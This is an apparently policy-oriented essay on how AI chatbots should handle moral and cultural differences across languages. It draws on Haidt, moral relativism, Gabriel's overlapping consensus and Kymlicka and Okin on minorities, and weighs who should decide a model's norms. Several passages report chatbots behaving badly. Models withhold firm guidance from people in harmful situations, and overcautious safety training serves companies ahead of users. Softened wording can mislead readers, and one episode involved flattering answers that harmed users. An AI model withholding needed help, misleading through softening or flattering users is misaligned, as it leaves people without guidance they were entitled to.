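Jonathan Haidt asked people in Philadelphia and in Recife, a poorer city in Brazil, to judge offensive acts designed to harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife were more likely to call these acts moral wrongs, but social class made a much bigger difference than location did. Graduates in Recife might therefore judge more like graduates in Philadelphia than like their poorer neighbors. This should worry a developer who recruits "local" raters at a university.

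Haidt's test was flawed because it asked whether the offender deserved punishment, and people punish breaches of both moral and conventional rules. Later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and also asked whether anyone was harmed. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they called harmless. Turiel's own team had found something similar in American students, many of whom judged incest wrong everywhere without mentioning harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is still unsettled whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures.

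The test remains useful for sorting raters' objections. A developer could ask raters whether an answer would still be wrong in another country, or if everyone at home stopped minding it. Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, a paper with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, suggests asking about the grounds for the judgement instead. A judgement is conventional if it rests on a social practice ("we don't speak to elders like that") and moral if it does not ("it humiliates her"). Neither method shows whether the rater is right, since someone can sincerely believe that a cruel rule is universal.

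Sorting norms this way also shows a limit of local tuning. People who think that mocking a prophet is wrong generally think it's wrong in Danish too, so a model that avoids such jokes only in Arabic treats their moral rule as a local custom. People who believe that gay men and women have equal rights everywhere will be just as unhappy with a model that avoids the subject in Cairo. Local versions can fully satisfy people who disagree about verb endings, but in a moral dispute they are at best a compromise that neither side finds fully satisfying.

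### Relativism, human rights and overlapping consensus

A relativist might answer that there is nothing beyond the truce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, revised in June 2026, separates the observation that societies disagree deeply about morality from the stronger claim that moral truth is relative. On the stronger view, "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Gilbert Harman bases this view on implicit agreements that some people have entered and others have not. David Velleman argues that communities classify actions differently, so they may have no common act to disagree about.

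Relativism appeals to many people because it seems to support tolerance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* mentions the argument that it encourages us to understand other cultures on their own terms. But most philosophers deny that tolerance follows from relativism. If all moral truths are relative, so is the duty to tolerate others. Most relativists also apply the standards of the person making the judgement, not those of the person being judged. On that view, a Californian company that applied Californian standards in Lagos would not be making a mistake.

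Reformers raise a harder problem for relativism. A Dalit who calls the caste order unjust is saying something false by the standards of a caste society, and a model that followed those standards would have to contradict her. Relativists can correctly reply that every society contains several competing standards, but then a developer who wants to follow the local standard still has to choose among them.

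Anthropologists have struggled for decades over which norms may vary by culture. As the United Nations prepared its declaration of human rights, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) warned against including only Western values. Europeans and Americans had long used claims of cultural superiority to justify exploiting other peoples, a history that should trouble any company that assumes its own rubric is correct. But the statement also proposed a worldwide standard of its own, that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. That standard offers little to a woman whose society defines her freedom as obedience. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* instead treats rights as inherent in every person, while opposing any jurisdiction that imposes its own interpretation on another.

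Human rights give developers a minimum standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that scholars have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights against violence, which have broad support, rule out only a few things a chatbot might do. Rights to goods such as health care would guide it more but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, and none of them covers how bluntly to criticize a business plan. Two raters who both endorse free expression and human dignity could still disagree completely about whether a cartoon is acceptable.

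Gabriel therefore turns to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral beliefs agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons. A Muslim might think a chatbot must not mislead the café owner because God forbids deceit, and a utilitarian might think so because bad leases cause misery. They can agree on this principle without converting each other or imposing a complete morality on anyone.

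Gabriel gives three reasons why the consensus should be global: a national consensus can be oppressive, groups with different moralities come into conflict, and AI might be hard to divide by country. Regional modules that take few resources to build have weakened the last reason, but the other two still hold.

The consensus may be only verbal, though. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed greatly over what these meant. Private industry had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. He concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature. People can agree on "fairness" in these documents while meaning different things by it, as they can with "respectful" in a rubric. Even a real consensus could be wrong, since many people once accepted practices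 that we now consider gravely unjust.

Where people disagree, Gabriel suggests asking what they would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the Hindi-speaking or the Russian-speaking owner would probably accept different forms of politeness in each language, but not a lower chance of learning that the rent is ruinous. Someone who might be a gay teenager in Lagos would want the model to talk with them. The weakness of this thought experiment is that people tend to choose the values they already hold, so an Englishman, a Nigerian bishop and I might each reach a different answer.

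### Can manner be separated from substance?

Most of these approaches allow manner to vary, and OpenAI lets regional versions of ChatGPT change tone but not facts. But it is hard to change manner without changing substance. In Anthropic's example of the café owner, softer wording has changed the substance if it leaves the Hindi speaker thinking that the business will probably survive, even if the Hindi and Russian speakers get the same figures.

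Defenders of softening reply that local readers understand the criticism behind it. Someone used to indirect criticism may read "you might enjoy taking another look at costs" as a clear warning, and could wrongly take a blunt answer as contempt. This is plausible, given that British and American readers interpret "quite" differently. On this view, a response should be judged by what the reader believes after reading it.

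Readers can decode a softened warning only if the model uses it selectively. Suppose half of all plans will fail, and the model adds the hint about costs to 90 percent of the failing plans and 10 percent of the sound ones. A reader who knows this can infer a 90 percent chance of failure from the hint. If the model also adds it to 80 percent of the sound plans, the chance drops to 53 percent, and local knowledge can't recover the warning.

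It also depends on who is reading. If 90 percent of locals but only 40 percent of newcomers understand the hint, and newcomers are 15 percent of users, then newcomers make up just over half of those who miss the warning. Locals may struggle too, because they know which of their friends praise everything but don't have that history with a chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested this properly. Researchers could show speakers of each language answers about plans of known quality, then ask how likely each plan is to fail and whether they would sign the lease. Until someone does, answer C is safer, as it is courteous throughout but states the problem plainly once.

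*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found that online communities give people in clearly harmful situations permission to act, while models withheld it in their advice. The paper calls this difference functional, not stylistic. Telling a woman with a violent husband to "reflect on your needs" may contain no false statement, but it helps her less than "you can leave". A rule that protects only facts would let a regional version of a model drop "you can leave". OpenAI also promises easy access to safety-critical information, which would help if it covers permission to act as well as phone numbers.

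Changing a single word can sometimes change what a sentence claims. Calling two married women "close friends" may be tactful in some places, but it's false. It is therefore much safer for a developer to let the model choose a gentler verb ending than a gentler noun.

### Minorities within a culture

That woman may belong to a minority whose own leaders want her to stay. Political philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1990s. In *Multicultural Citizenship*, Will Kymlicka defends special rights for cultural minorities on the grounds that people need a secure culture in which to make meaningful choices. He argues that liberals should generally accept external protections, which shield a group from the larger society, and reject internal restrictions, which let the group suppress its own members' dissent.

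The distinction carries over to chatbots fairly well. A model helps protect a group from outside pressure if it speaks the group's indigenous language properly and doesn't keep correcting speakers towards the majority's manners. Refusing to explain divorce law to the group's women, however, restricts them from within. A community council might ask for both, and a developer could grant only the first.

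Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, thought Kymlicka's test was too weak because much of the control over women takes place at home, through upbringing and housework, where no formal rule restricts anyone. The people who speak for a group are also often its older men, so Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights. For a developer, this means a panel nominated by community leaders isn't enough, and some raters should be young women who can answer privately.

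Critics objected that Okin judged other cultures by Western standards and treated women who defend those cultures as dupes. That's a fair warning, and Valentini's test of genuine commitment runs the same risk if outsiders decide whose commitment is genuine. A chatbot can't be neutral about whether a woman should have information about her options, but it can avoid some of this risk by informing her without pushing her. It can explain how she could leave or stay and what each would probably involve, so that she can keep her tradition knowing that she had a choice.

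### Who may decide?

Coyne distinguishes witnesses from representatives. Raters can be good witnesses to what a sentence conveys in their language, and they have a good claim to be heard about it. But they don't represent anyone, and they have little claim to decide what a model should do, because the developer chooses, pays and can replace them, and users cannot hold them to account.

Each user has a strong claim over how the model speaks to them, because its answers affect them. Valentini thinks guests should take off their shoes if the host cares about it, and a chatbot can defer to a user's preferred pronoun on the same grounds. The claim is weaker when the answers also affect other people. A user's right to choose blunt criticism doesn't include a right to have the model produce abuse of Dalits. Users can also enjoy answers that harm them, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

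Gabriel lists the usual arguments for majority voting: it may produce better decisions, it counts people equally, and more of them end up living under rules they have endorsed. These arguments are strongest when everyone needs the same rule, which is rarely true of private chats. The neighbors lose nothing if one person's chatbot is blunt, so a local majority of 62 percent that prefers gentle criticism has no good reason to impose it on everyone else. The majority has a better claim to decide how a tutor in state schools or a chatbot at the tax office should behave, because many people must share it.

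States can make binding law, and elected governments answer to voters for it. OpenAI says governments keep asking to build AI with it, since few countries can develop frontier models alone. Turning them all away would leave their citizens with a foreign company's norms. But a government that its people can't remove has a much weaker claim to speak for them, and even an elected one has an interest in how a chatbot describes it. The UAE, for example, reportedly wants a chatbot to follow the monarchy's line. Gabriel rejects the idea that governing a territory gives someone the right to determine how AI is used there. A state should be able to correct the emergency number a chatbot gives, but not change an accurate account of its last election.

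Companies have to choose some default before launch, and they are responsible for what they sell. A company may also refuse to help persecute people, no matter how many local people want it to. This justifies a veto over its own conduct, but not a right to set manners for the whole world. Nobody elected the company, and its interests can differ from its users'. *Recognition Without Authorization* argues that safety training puts companies' aversion to risk ahead of the firm guidance people may need to escape harm.

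The broadest group with a claim to a say is everyone affected, including people who never use the chatbot, such as the Dalits in a joke it writes or a tenant whose landlord uses it to draft an eviction notice. The American Anthropological Association similarly wants "all interested parties" and their representatives to formulate and ratify the laws that recognize human rights. No company can assemble all these people, and giving them an equal say on every question would make no sense. For example, a Norwegian who speaks no Korean has no stake in which Korean verb endings a model uses, but does have a stake in whether models help governments track dissidents.

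Who decides should therefore depend on the question. Gabriel describes a proposal by Prasad in which people may delegate low-level rules but an AI's "constitution" needs stronger public endorsement. Varshney, whom *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* cites, makes the compatible argument from Indian philosophy that alignment should include *viśeṣa-dharma*, or context-specific duty, alongside universal principles. Korean speakers could settle the verb endings through ordinary local rating, while a rule about discussing minorities would need to be decided by a much wider public, including those minorities.

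That public could decide by combining individual views with a formula from social choice theory. Apart from the mathematical problems of voting, Gabriel notes that people's preferences are often inconsistent and that such methods can't settle whose views should count. Giving each country one vote would give an Icelander thousands of times as much influence as an Indian, but Iceland would have almost no influence if each person had one vote.

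Public deliberation is the more promising option for moral disputes, because people can hear reasons and change their minds before voting. A developer or an international body could draw participants by lot from many countries, translate everything, and reserve extra places for minorities whom the rule would affect. Gabriel adds that people's active endorsement gives a rule legitimacy that a good argument alone can't. He also wants any process to allow for the possibility that most people are morally wrong, which suggests that rules should come up for review and that a losing minority should be able to reopen them. But deliberation is slow, and confident speakers can dominate it. Whoever writes the agenda also has a lot of influence, and could ask an assembly only how politely a model should decline to discuss a minority's rights, without letting it consider whether the model should decline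 at all.

Participants also need some power over the result. In OpenAI's public-input experiment, people ranked answers but never approved the final wording. A company still makes the final decision unless it commits, voluntarily or because a law requires it, to follow what participants decide. For example, it could promise to adopt an assembly's decisions on a published list of topics and to give public reasons whenever it refuses.
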